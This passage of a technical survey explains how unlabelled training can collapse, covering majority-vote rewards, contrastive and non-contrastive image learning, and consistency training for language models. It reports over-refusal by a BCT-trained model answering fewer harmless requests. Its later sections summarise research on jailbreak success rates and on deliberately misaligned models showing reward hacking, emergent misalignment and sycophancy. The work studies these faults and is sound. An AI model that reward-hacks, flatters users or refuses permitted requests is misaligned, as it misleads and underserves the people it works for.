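| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, about 20% of rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. It made the same number of errors as the random flips at 20%, but all of its errors taught the model to prefer shorter text. Agreement for the majority vote was 1 within measurement error on all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested.

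In these terms, collapse begins when many of the wrong majority answers are the same. If the majority answer is wrongly 7 on one problem and 112 on another, the errors largely cancel, but they add up once many of the wrong answers are 1. Yes/no questions are probably riskier, because each has only one wrong answer, and a model slightly biased towards "yes" will make many of its errors by answering "yes". The behaviour of MedGemma and of Ding's network is consistent with this, although Wilson and colleagues did not test yes/no questions. They do expect the majority vote to fail where a misconception is widespread, or where repeated training on the same problems lets errors accumulate.

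The explanation also accounts for improvements that a vote on a single problem could not produce. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the majority-vote reward and tested it on 134 difficult problems outside the training set. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from fresh sampling alone. The improvement must have come from correct majorities on other problems.

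Majority-vote training still ended with lower accuracy than training on true answers. On the full test of 500 problems, it raised the accuracy of a 64-response majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on true answers. The errors at successive steps were not quite independent, and accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. Over the 20 updates of majority-vote training, the gap between reward and accuracy widened from 9 to 15 percentage points, while in the run with true answers it stayed at 9 to 10.

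These runs are too short to show whether collapse would have followed. Their 20 training updates of 256 problems each covered 5,120 problems, while the DAPO model had seen at least 6,400 when its accuracy peaked. The majority-vote model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, which Wilson and colleagues do not analyse, and the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. Their results support using the majority vote in place of true answers early in training, on problems that have true answers, but the car ban has no true update for the vote to approximate.

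### Locking into an early lead

Training can also go wrong without making the model ignore its input. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study how a majority-vote reward locks in an answer to each question separately. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they went on training for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

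When two answers start out almost equally likely, luck strongly affects which one the model settles on. Suppose a judge is evenly split on the car ban and gives eight verdicts, five for the ban and three against. Each verdict for the ban earns a reward of 1 and each verdict against earns 0, so the average is 5/8. Training compares each reward with this average, which raises the score of "for" in proportion to 5/8 × 3/8 and lowers the score of "against" by the same amount. The next eight verdicts are then a little more likely to favour the ban, which makes another push in that direction more likely. If the first eight verdicts had been three for and five against, which was just as probable, training would have started pushing the judge towards the opposite conclusion.

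Hwang and colleagues calculate the odds of this race. When each answer has its own adjustable score and the training steps are small, the probability that the second-placed answer wins is approximately

P(Y > g / (σ√η)),

where Y is a standard normal random variable, g is the initial gap between the two leading scores, η is the step size and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In their illustration, with η = 0.02 and eight responses per step, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, a step size one quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. Smaller steps thus make the result follow the model's initial preference more reliably, whether or not that preference is correct.

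In a real network the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of an unpopular third answer can also lower that of one of the leading answers. Hwang and colleagues measured this coupling before training and used it to predict which answer the model would settle on for each question. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the parameters. The theory covers single-token answers, such as the letter a judge uses to name the winner.

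Lock-in can take a judge that was almost evenly split on a contested question and make it confident in whichever verdict the first few random samples favored. A developer could check for this without labels by training the judge several times with different random seeds and comparing the verdicts. If half of the trained judges firmly support the car ban and half firmly oppose it, their confidence is not evidence about the merits of the ban.

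Encouraging the model to explore, for instance by sampling more varied responses, does not correct a wrong majority. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the correct answer survived for a time as a minority before the wrong majority became almost irreversible. Exploration could prolong that period, but the reward disfavors the minority answer throughout. If two of eight responses are correct and the other six give the same wrong answer, training lowers the score of the correct answer in proportion to 2/8 × 6/8. If none of the eight were correct, training would not directly change that score.

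More varied sampling gives a minority answer a better chance of winning an occasional vote by luck, but it helps right and wrong answers equally. To favour correct answers, the training would need information about the question beyond how often the model gives each answer.

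## How negative examples prevent collapse in self-supervised learning

A standard way to prevent collapse in image models is to penalise matching outputs on unrelated pictures. These models learn from pictures without labels, so their training resembles training a debate judge on questions without an answer key.

### Two views of one picture

In self-supervised learning, a program computes the training targets from the data itself. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that makes two randomly altered copies of each picture by cropping it, distorting its colours and blurring it. These changes are called augmentations, and each altered copy is called a view. A network called the encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, the representation. A smaller network, the projection head, turns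 the representation into a vector z, and training rewards similarity between the vectors of a picture's two views. After training, the developer discards the projection head and uses the representation for other tasks.

A cropped and recoloured photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Training an encoder to give both versions the same output is meant to make it represent what the changes leave intact, such as the dog. But the encoder can also match the outputs by producing the same vector for every image, so rewarding similarity alone permits collapse. Because an encoder starts with random parameters, collapse destroys less learned ability than it would in a pretrained language model.

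SimCLR therefore also compares each view with views of other pictures. A batch of N pictures produces 2N views. Each view has one partner from the same picture, and the other 2(N − 1) views are its negative examples.

To test an encoder, Chen and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations, using labels from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of pictures. The largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy, the same as a smaller standard network trained on labels from the start.

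### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It works like a multiple-choice question in which the network must pick out a view's partner from a list of candidates. For one view, the loss is

ℓ = −ln [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))].

s⁺ is the similarity between the view's vector and its partner's, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the view's vector and that of one negative example. Σ sums over all the negative examples. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability of picking the partner, and its negative logarithm is zero when that probability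 is 1.

A higher s⁺ lowers the loss. The sum in the denominator, the contrastive term, raises the loss when the view resembles the negative examples.

With 256 candidates, one partner and 255 negative examples, an encoder that gives every picture the same vector makes all the similarities 1 and the fraction 1/256. The loss is then ln 256, or about 5.55, at any temperature. If instead partners match exactly, negative examples lie at right angles to the view, and the temperature is 0.1, the fraction is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 255), or about 0.989, and the loss is about 0.01.

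An encoder can also collapse partially by sorting the pictures into a few equal groups and giving every picture in a group the same vector, with the vectors of different groups at right angles to each other. With two groups, the partner has the same vector as 127 negative examples, so the loss is ln 128.

| Encoder | Loss with 256 candidates, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One vector for every picture | 5.55 |
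| Two equal groups | 4.85 |
| Sixteen equal groups | 2.77 |
| A different vector for each picture, all at right angles | 0.01 |

The temperature τ affects how much the encoder lowers its loss by separating pictures. At τ = 1, the last encoder in the table would have a loss of 4.55, only 1 less than the constant encoder's. In one set of SimCLR runs, accuracy was 58.0% at τ = 1, 64.4% at 0.1 and 59.7% at 0.05. The encoder trained at 0.05 picked the right partner more often than the one trained at 0.1 (90.5% of cases compared with 87.8%) despite its lower accuracy, so success at the matching game is an imperfect guide to the quality of the representation.

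Van den Oord and colleagues also connect the loss to mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With K candidates and an average loss L, the information that the two views' vectors share is at least

ln K − L.

For the constant encoder, this lower bound is 5.55 − 5.55 = 0, which is correct because a constant carries no information. For two groups it is 0.69, or ln 2, which is the information in one yes/no answer. The bound cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of candidates, so showing that the vectors share more information requires more candidates. The bound is better for detecting collapse than for measuring the quality of representations. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) cites earlier evidence that optimising a tighter bound can produce worse representations.

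### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola explain the loss through two properties. Alignment means that the two views of a picture have nearby vectors. Uniformity means that the vectors of all the pictures spread evenly over the sphere of possible directions. They measure the two as

L_align = E[‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²] and L_uniform = ln E[e^(−2‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)],

where x and x⁺ are views of the same picture, and x and y in the second formula are independent draws from the data. Lower is better for both. L_align is the squared-distance consistency loss again, applied to vectors, and a constant encoder scores a perfect 0 on it. The same encoder gets the worst possible score on L_uniform, also 0, whereas vectors at right angles score −4.

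Wang and Isola prove that as the number M of negative examples grows, the InfoNCE loss minus ln M approaches

−(1/τ) E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[ln E[e^(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)]].

The dot stands for the similarity of two vectors, and x⁻ is a negative example. The first term is lowest when partners match exactly, and the second is lowest when the vectors are spread uniformly, if the encoder can achieve that. For a constant encoder, the terms are −1/τ and 1/τ, so the penalty for lack of uniformity cancels the gain from perfect alignment.

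The balance between the terms matters. Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a collection of pictures, with different weights on the alignment and uniformity losses. When alignment had a much larger weight than uniformity, the encoder mapped every picture to the same vector despite the uniformity term. This didn't happen when the ratio of alignment weight to uniformity weight was below about 4. Collapse can occur because real encoders can't match views exactly, and moving all the vectors closer together shrinks the remaining mismatches. With enough weight on alignment, that reduction outweighs the loss of uniformity. An encoder that aligned its views perfectly and also spread the pictures out would beat a constant one at any weighting.

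Another experiment started from an encoder trained at a poor temperature. Further training on either property alone improved that property but reduced accuracy and made the other property worse, while training on both steadily improved accuracy. But the two measures do not capture everything that makes InfoNCE work. Training on them directly gave slightly higher accuracy than InfoNCE on STL-10 (81.2% against 80.5%) but lower accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews (73.8% against 77.5%). Researchers still use the division between the two properties. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (2026), for example, applies it to labelled data in which some classes are much rarer than others.

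Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, gives the repelling part its own weight λ:

ℓ = −s⁺ + (λ/α) ln Σ e^(αs⁻),

where α is the inverse of the temperature. If partners match exactly, a constant encoder's loss is higher by λ than that of an encoder with its negative examples at right angles. The number of negative examples cancels out, so λ directly sets the price of collapse. Lee tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 for both parameters on ImageNet and got the best accuracy with α = 4 and λ = 2. In a variant that becomes SimCLR's loss at λ = 1, the best setting was again λ = 2, this time with α = 2. The usual equal weighting was therefore too weak on repulsion in both cases. Lee did not try values below 1, where the encoder would be most likely to collapse.

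### Negative examples that are not really different

The contrastive term assumes that two randomly chosen pictures usually differ in what matters. When they don't, the second picture is a false negative. For example, an encoder meant to recognise dogs should give photographs of two different dogs similar representations, but the loss pushes those representations apart.

The frequency of false negatives depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, one random pair in 1,000 is a false negative. With ten, it is one in ten, or about 25 of 255 negative examples. In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020) found that an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, performed better when they used the labels to draw negative examples only from other classes than when they drew them at random.

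Their correction works without labels for individual pictures. Let q be the probability that a random picture belongs to the same class as the current one. A random sample is then a mixture, with a share q of same-class pictures and a share 1 − q of true negatives. For the average value of e^(similarity), this gives

average over true negatives = (average over random pictures − q × average over same-class pictures) / (1 − q).

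The correction uses other views of the current picture in place of same-class pictures, and the developer estimates or tunes q. It raised SimCLR's accuracy on STL-10 by 4.26%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where false negatives are rarer, it raised another contrastive method's accuracy only from 73.6% to 74.6%. For yes/no verdicts, q would be about one half, far higher than on either dataset.

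False negatives also make it harder to choose useful negative examples. An encoder learns more about dogs from a picture of a wolf than from a picture of a teapot, so some methods favour negative examples whose vectors are already close to the current picture's, but these are also the most likely to be other dogs. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), the highest accuracy on STL-10 came from combining this kind of sampling with the correction for false negatives. Lee notes that lowering the temperature carries a similar risk because it concentrates the repulsion on the most similar pictures.

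Uneven classes make false negatives more common. If dogs make up 30% of a collection, then 30% of the random negative examples for a dog are other dogs. Lee trained SimCLR on two sets of 115,846 ImageNet pictures and tested both encoders on the same pictures. Accuracy was 20.8% when the training classes were equally common and 13.7% when a few classes dominated. False negatives may explain only part of that gap, because the uneven set also contained few examples of the rare classes.

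### Batch size and the choice of augmentation

SimCLR takes its negative examples from the current batch, so larger batches supply more of them. Chen and colleagues used batches of 256 to 8,192 pictures, and the largest gave each view 16,382 negative examples. Large batches did clearly better after 100 passes through the data, but the gap shrank or disappeared with longer training, which also exposes the encoder to more negative examples.

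Preventing complete collapse doesn't require a large batch. Even with a single negative example, a constant encoder has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, which training can reduce by making the encoder tell the two candidates apart. With 16,383 candidates, the constant encoder's loss rises only to 9.70. The extra candidates mainly train the encoder to make finer distinctions. One random picture probably differs from a picture of a dog in many obvious ways, but among 16,382 random pictures, several will differ from it only in detail.

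The augmentations matter more for what the encoder learns. With cropping alone, two views of a picture usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram is enough to tell pictures apart. They suggest that the encoder can use this shortcut to match partners without recognising any objects. Distorting the colours makes the shortcut less reliable. When they increased the distortion from one eighth of its standard strength to full strength, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of a network trained on labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Stronger distortion therefore seems to help SimCLR by blocking the shortcut, not by making the pictures better training data.

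An augmentation can also remove information that a later task needs. For example, an encoder that has learned to ignore colour may be poor at telling flowers apart. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites evidence that some augmentations make a feature harder to learn by destroying the information behind it. When Chen and colleagues added random rotation to the augmentations, a classifier could recover a picture's rotation from the final vector z only 25.6% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing. It succeeded 67.6% of the time from the representation before the projection head, which is the one developers keep. The rotation information was therefore discarded in the projection head, the part of the network closest to the loss.

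### Dimensional collapse despite negative examples

Negative examples push vectors apart, but the encoder can still leave some available directions unused. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) found this in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. They trained SimCLR on ImageNet, collected its 128-dimensional vectors for a separate set of pictures, and measured how much the vectors varied in each independent direction. In some directions the variation had fallen to zero.

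Jing and colleagues identify two causes, which they derive for linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The first is strong augmentation. In a network with one layer, the weights W change at the rate

dW/dt = WX, with X = D − A,

where D measures how much different pictures vary in each direction and A measures how much the augmentations vary them. Both are weighted averages over the batch. If X stayed constant, a direction with a D of 1 and an A of 0.5 would grow in proportion to e^(0.5t), but one with an A of 2 would shrink in proportion to e^(−t). The network thus stops using any direction in which the augmentations cause more variation than the real differences between pictures do. In a simulation, Jing and colleagues gave the data equal variation in 16 directions and added noise to eight of them. With enough noise, some of the weight matrix's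 singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on each direction, vanished.

The second cause operates even when augmentation is weak, provided the network has at least two layers. During training the layers line up, so that each direction passes through both of them with strengths σ₁ and σ₂. The first strength grows at the rate

dσ₁/dt = c σ₁σ₂²,

and the second follows the same rule with the layers exchanged. The number c depends on X and is positive when augmentation is weak. If the two strengths are equal, each grows in proportion to its own cube. With the same c, a direction that starts five times as strong grows 125 times as fast. The weakest directions are left so far behind that the output hardly uses them, and in a simulation of a two-layer network the smallest strengths stayed well below the rest.

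This theory explains only part of what happens in a real encoder. Jing and colleagues extend it to some nonlinear networks, but they say that it does not fully explain why a nonlinear projection head protects the representation. In their experiments, SimCLR's accuracy was 66.5% with the usual two-layer head, 61.1% with a linear head and 51.5% with no head, in which case the representation suffered dimensional collapse. When they removed the head and applied the loss to only some of the representation's coordinates, accuracy was 62.7%, slightly higher than with the linear head.

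Each successful version partly shields some of the network from the loss. That would be hard to do for a debate judge, because the consistency objective acts on the verdict, which is the output people want to use.

Dimensional collapse can be measured without labels. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that the number of directions an encoder uses is a good indicator of how well it will do on later tasks. Researchers can therefore compare encoders before labelling a test set, although the count doesn't show what the directions represent.

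### Which differences the encoder keeps

The sixteen-group encoder in the table has a loss of 2.77 whether it sorts pictures by kind of animal or by dominant colour, as long as the groups are equally large and the augmentations don't move pictures between them. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) studies this problem, which it calls feature suppression. A model uses some informative features and ignores others, often preferring simple ones such as colour to complex ones such as shape. The paper concludes that minimising InfoNCE is not enough in general to prevent this. Adjusting the matching task can change which features the encoder learns, but learning one feature better often means learning another less well.

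The choice of negative examples has a similar influence. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model to recognise which piece of sound came next in a recording, then tested whether its output identified the individual speech sounds. Accuracy was 57.3% when all the negative examples came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, and 64.6% when they came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because the model could often find the right piece by voice alone when the speakers were mixed, but had to use what the person was saying when there was only one speaker.

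Both versions of the speech model used negative examples, and a constant output would have received the same penalty in each. A contrastive term makes a model distinguish between inputs, but it does not determine which differences the model keeps.

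## Preventing collapse without negative examples

Several image-learning methods avoid collapse without treating any two images as different. They are relevant to contested questions because a developer may not know which verdicts should differ. Some allow the constant solution but make it hard for the optimiser to reach. Others penalise outputs that vary too little across a batch. Developers of language models more often train the model to match fixed answers.

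### Predictors and stopped gradients

BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats the two views of a picture differently. The encoder turns one view into a vector, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other into a second vector. A small network, the predictor, is trained to predict the second vector from the first. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor but not the copy. The copy's parameters follow a running average of the encoder's, keeping about 99% or more of their old values at each step.

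Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, tested whether the slow copy is necessary. Their method, SimSiam, uses the same encoder for both views. In the terms of *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), the teacher and the student share their parameters. The loss is

L = −½ cos(h(z₁), sg(z₂)) − ½ cos(h(z₂), sg(z₁)),

where z₁ and z₂ are the vectors of the two views, h is the predictor and cos is the cosine similarity. The symbol sg marks a stopped gradient, which means that the update treats the vector as a fixed number even though the encoder produced it. Each view's vector therefore moves towards a target that does not move to meet it.

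A constant encoder still has the lowest possible loss, −1, if the predictor outputs the constant unchanged. Chen and He removed one part of the method at a time to find out what prevents collapse to this solution. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

| Version of SimSiam | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor and stopped gradient | 67.7% | no collapse |
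| Without the stopped gradient | 0.1% | collapse |
| Without the predictor | 0.1% | collapse |
| With a random predictor that never learns | 1.5% | the loss stays high |
| Without batch normalisation in the small networks | 34.6% | no collapse, but poor learning |

Without the stopped gradient, the loss dropped to −1 almost immediately and the vectors stopped varying between pictures. Accuracy was 0.1%, but that alone would not have proved collapse, because a network that fails to learn anything can score the same.

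Removing the predictor has the same effect as removing the stopped gradient. Without a predictor, the first half of the loss moves z₁ towards z₂ and the second half moves z₂ towards z₁, so the two vectors approach each other as they would under the plain consistency loss, but at half the speed.

Training can avoid collapse without the slow copy. Grill and colleagues first reported 0.3% accuracy when they removed it, but in a later version of their paper they reached 66.9% without it by raising the predictor's learning rate tenfold. The copy may still improve accuracy. In Chen and He's reproductions, after 800 passes through ImageNet, BYOL, which uses the copy, scored 74.3%, compared with 71.3% for SimSiam, which doesn't, and 70.4% for SimCLR, which relies on negative examples.

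### Why training misses the constant solution

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between two tasks, choosing a target vector for each picture and fitting the encoder to those targets. Training still worked when they computed the targets for a whole pass through the data in advance, which supports this hypothesis. They say the hypothesis does not explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. They guess that a randomly initialised network rarely starts out giving every picture the same output, and that the alternation makes it hard to reach that state because no step adjusts all the targets together.

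Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) give a more detailed account in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. They analyse linear networks, and a version with a single direction is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose real differences between pictures have a variance of 1 in this direction and the augmentations add a variance of σ². The encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, has strength η. With squared distance as the loss, the encoder's strength changes at the rate

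- −w[(1 − p)² + σ²(1 + p²) + η] without the stopped gradient,
- −w(σ² + η) with the stopped gradient but no predictor,
- w[p(1 − (1 + σ²)p) − η] with both.

In the first two cases, the encoder's strength always shrinks towards zero, so the encoder loses the direction. These are the two versions that collapsed in Chen and He's experiment. With both components, p(1 − (1 + σ²)p) can exceed η, and then the encoder's strength grows.

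The predictor changes too, and over time w² approaches p², so the two strengths become equal. Zero is still a stable solution. With σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.15, strengths that start equal settle at 0.6 if they start above 0.2 and shrink to zero if they start below it. Raising η above 0.2 makes them shrink to zero from any starting point.

To test their account, Tian and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with one they calculated directly from the statistics of its inputs. It performed about as well on ImageNet as a trained two-layer predictor. Their equations leave out nonlinear layers and the rescaling of vectors to length one, so they explain the tendency better than they predict what a particular network will do.

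The stopped gradient has a similar effect in a different task. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), a small network learns vectors for handwritten digits and their labels together. Without a stopped gradient, the smallest distance between two label vectors shrinks towards zero while the loss becomes extremely low. With it, the distance levels off and accuracy stays high, but the loss stops falling sooner, so a developer who chose the run with the lower loss would choose the collapsed one.

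Avoiding complete collapse does not guarantee a good representation. In the one-direction model, each direction has to start above the threshold to survive, so a network could keep some directions and lose others. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) found this partial collapse in SimSiam, which used only some of its directions when the network was too small for the dataset. The extent of the collapse, measured without labels, predicted accuracy on later tasks. Training on new portions of the data over time, combined with repeated passes, raised a small network's accuracy on ImageNet by up to 18 percentage points.

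A language model already gives useful answers before this training starts, so a method that depends on the starting point has more to preserve. But its protection against collapse might also depend on the size of the model and the number of questions, as it does for SimSiam. If so, a developer could not assume that a training recipe that is safe for one judge is safe for another.

### Constraints on a whole batch

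A penalty on batch statistics raises the loss for a constant output, whatever the model's initial weights. VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), adds two such penalties to the squared distance between views. The first is max(0, 1 − S) for each coordinate of the output vector, where S is that coordinate's standard deviation across the batch. This penalty is 1 for a constant output and zero once S reaches 1. The second is the sum of the squared covariances between different coordinates, divided by the number of coordinates.

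Making the encoder use all its coordinates requires both penalties. Suppose an encoder with four coordinates sets all of them to +1 for half the pictures and −1 for the other half. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, so the variance penalty is zero. But the 12 ordered pairs of different coordinates each have a covariance of 1, so the covariance penalty is 12/4 = 3. The encoder can lower it by making the coordinates represent different things.

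Barlow Twins, by Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), combines these requirements in a table of correlations between the coordinates of one view and those of the other. Each coordinate's correlation with the same coordinate in the other view should be 1, which requires it to vary between pictures but not between views. The correlation between different coordinates should be 0.

Other methods sort pictures into groups and require balanced use of the groups. Chen and He describe one such method, SwAV, which assigns the pictures in each batch to groups of equal size and trains the network to predict the group of one view of a picture from another view. An encoder that put every picture in the same group would violate the equal-size constraint.

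Researchers have more recently tried to replace several safeguards with one principle. In their 2025 paper on collapse-proof learning, Sansone and colleagues compare each picture's vector with a fixed set of random codes. They prove that their combination of codes and loss encourages vectors that are grouped and uncorrelated, which is enough to keep the representation, its dimensions and its clusters from collapsing. They tested the method on image collections no larger than a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

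*LeJEPA*, by Balestriero and LeCun (2025), instead makes the vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. They argue that this distribution minimises the expected error on later tasks unknown during training. The method enforces it with little computation by projecting the vectors onto random lines and testing whether the values on each line follow a standard bell curve. It needs neither a stopped gradient nor a slow copy, and it reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a large network.

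These constraints are much weaker when the output is a single verdict. A covariance penalty needs at least two coordinates, so only the variance requirement remains, and a rule that picks the verdict by topic can meet it. Ding's bonus for balanced answers had the same weakness.

A balance requirement also needs a target, and a wrong target creates errors. If 80% of the proposals in a collection deserved rejection, a judge that had to approve half of them would be wrong on at least 30%. The right target is known for the labels A and B. When the experimenter shows every debate in both orders, A should win exactly half the time, regardless of the merits. But a judge that favours the same position whichever label it has already meets that condition, so enforcing it separately adds nothing.

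### Frozen targets in language models

A pretrained language model can provide its own training targets before training begins. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the developer first collects the model's answers to clean prompts, then adds an irrelevant cue to each prompt, such as "I like answer A", and trains the model to still give the stored answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations (the numbers its layers compute) instead of its words.

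The target changes the objective itself. If f₀(x) is the original model's probability of "yes" on the clean prompt and f(x′) is the trained model's on the wrapped one, a squared-distance version of the loss is

E[(f(x′) − f₀(x))²].

The best constant output is the average of f₀, and its loss equals the variance of f₀ across questions. If the original model gave "yes" a probability of 80% on half the questions and 20% on the rest, collapsing to a constant 50% would give a loss of 0.09, while keeping the original answers would give zero. The penalty for collapse shrinks with this variance. If the original model gives 50% on every contested question, always answering 50% has zero loss.

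ACT's loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the initial model's activations on the clean prompt, averaged over layers and prompt positions. Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching would help by copying clean activations into a small Gemma model while it read a wrapped prompt. The model resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Training at every position made the model diverge, so they matched only the ending the two prompts shared.

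Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without lowering general accuracy. They differed more on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of these attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. On average over two benchmarks, the BCT model complied with 5.7% of attacks and answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The ACT model complied with 38.1% of attacks but answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Neither model collapsed, but BCT made the model more cautious than necessary.

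Results also depended on what was matched in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and switch it off to get targets from the original model. BCT eliminated the effect of attacks that put compliant opening words into the model's reply. It also nearly eliminated displays of frustration after repeated rejection, although the researchers had edited the target answers for tone. All three methods that matched internal states made the frustration worse.

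For a debate judge, a paraphrase or a typing error fits this scheme, since the original question can serve as the clean prompt. An order swap doesn't fit, because neither order is the clean one. The developer could instead use the original judge's average support for each side across the two orders as the target. But if that judge always picked the first speech, the target would be 50% on every debate, and training towards it would remove the position bias by producing a judge that never favours either side.

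### Rephrased questions and slower copies

Reinforcement learning allows the target to improve during training. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two changes to the majority-vote reward that led to collapse in earlier experiments. In the first, another model rephrases each mathematics problem, and the majority answer to one wording serves as the label for the other. In the second, a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the majority answer. At the start of training, the copy's parameters move about 1% of the way toward the current model's at each step, and by the end they barely move. After 300 steps, the initial parameter values would still have a weight of a little under a quarter in the copy.

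Training with rephrased problems stayed stable on the MATH collection but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,100 problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the MATH problems can be reworded in more varied ways. They call the method "contrastive agreement", but it does not penalise matching answers to different problems, so a model that always gives the same answer still earns the full reward. Rephrasing can at most make this solution harder to find during training.

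The slow copy kept training stable on both collections. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO-14k, on four mathematics tests.

| Source of the training labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Current model, same wording | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Current model, other wording | 78.4% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 11.9% |
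| Copy that never changes | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Slow copy | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Slow copy, other wording | 81.6% | 92.3% | 53.8% | 17.7% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The majority-vote model's scores are far too high for a collapsed model, so they presumably come from before it collapsed. Comparing against them therefore understates the practical value of a stable run, because the developer does not need to know when to stop training.

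The unchanging copy provided a completely fixed target, and the accuracy of its labels stayed nearly flat, while the slow copy's labels became more accurate as the model improved. Under the ordinary majority vote, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which the model correctly derives 142 and then gives 0 as its final answer, much like the responses Rahman and colleagues found.

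On the car ban, an experimenter could not check whether the slow copy had improved. If the judge drifted towards approving every ban, the copy would follow after a delay. The mathematics experiments show that this delay can prevent collapse within a run of a few hundred steps, but they give no reason to think it would prevent a slow drift over a longer run.

A penalty on divergence from the initial model creates a different kind of anchor. Training then maximises

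E[reward − β × KL(current model‖initial model)],

where β is the weight of the penalty. If the initial model answers "1" to a problem with probability q, a model that always answers "1" must diverge from it by at least ln(1/q). For q = 1%, this minimum is 4.6. Suppose that collapse raises the average majority share from 60% to 100%, a gain of 0.4. With β = 0.001, the weight that Shafayat and colleagues used, the minimum penalty is only 0.0046, which helps to explain why it did not stop the collapse. For the minimum penalty to cancel the gain, β would have to be about 0.09. At that weight, the penalty would also discourage useful changes, such as raising a correct answer from a probability of 10% to near certainty.

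### Faults that survive training

A frozen target preserves what the model already did, including its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could therefore make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only prompts on which the original model already behaved well. For jailbreaks, they selected cases in which the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, which was possible because a refusal is easy to recognise. Nobody can filter a judge's verdicts on the car ban this way, because it is much harder to tell which verdicts are correct.

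Africa and Mani examined what happens when the starting model is bad. They applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT, to 108 deliberately misaligned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Besides reward hacking and sycophancy, they studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour more widely, and a spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a positive rating.

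| Fault | Share of runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change with BCT | Average change with ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

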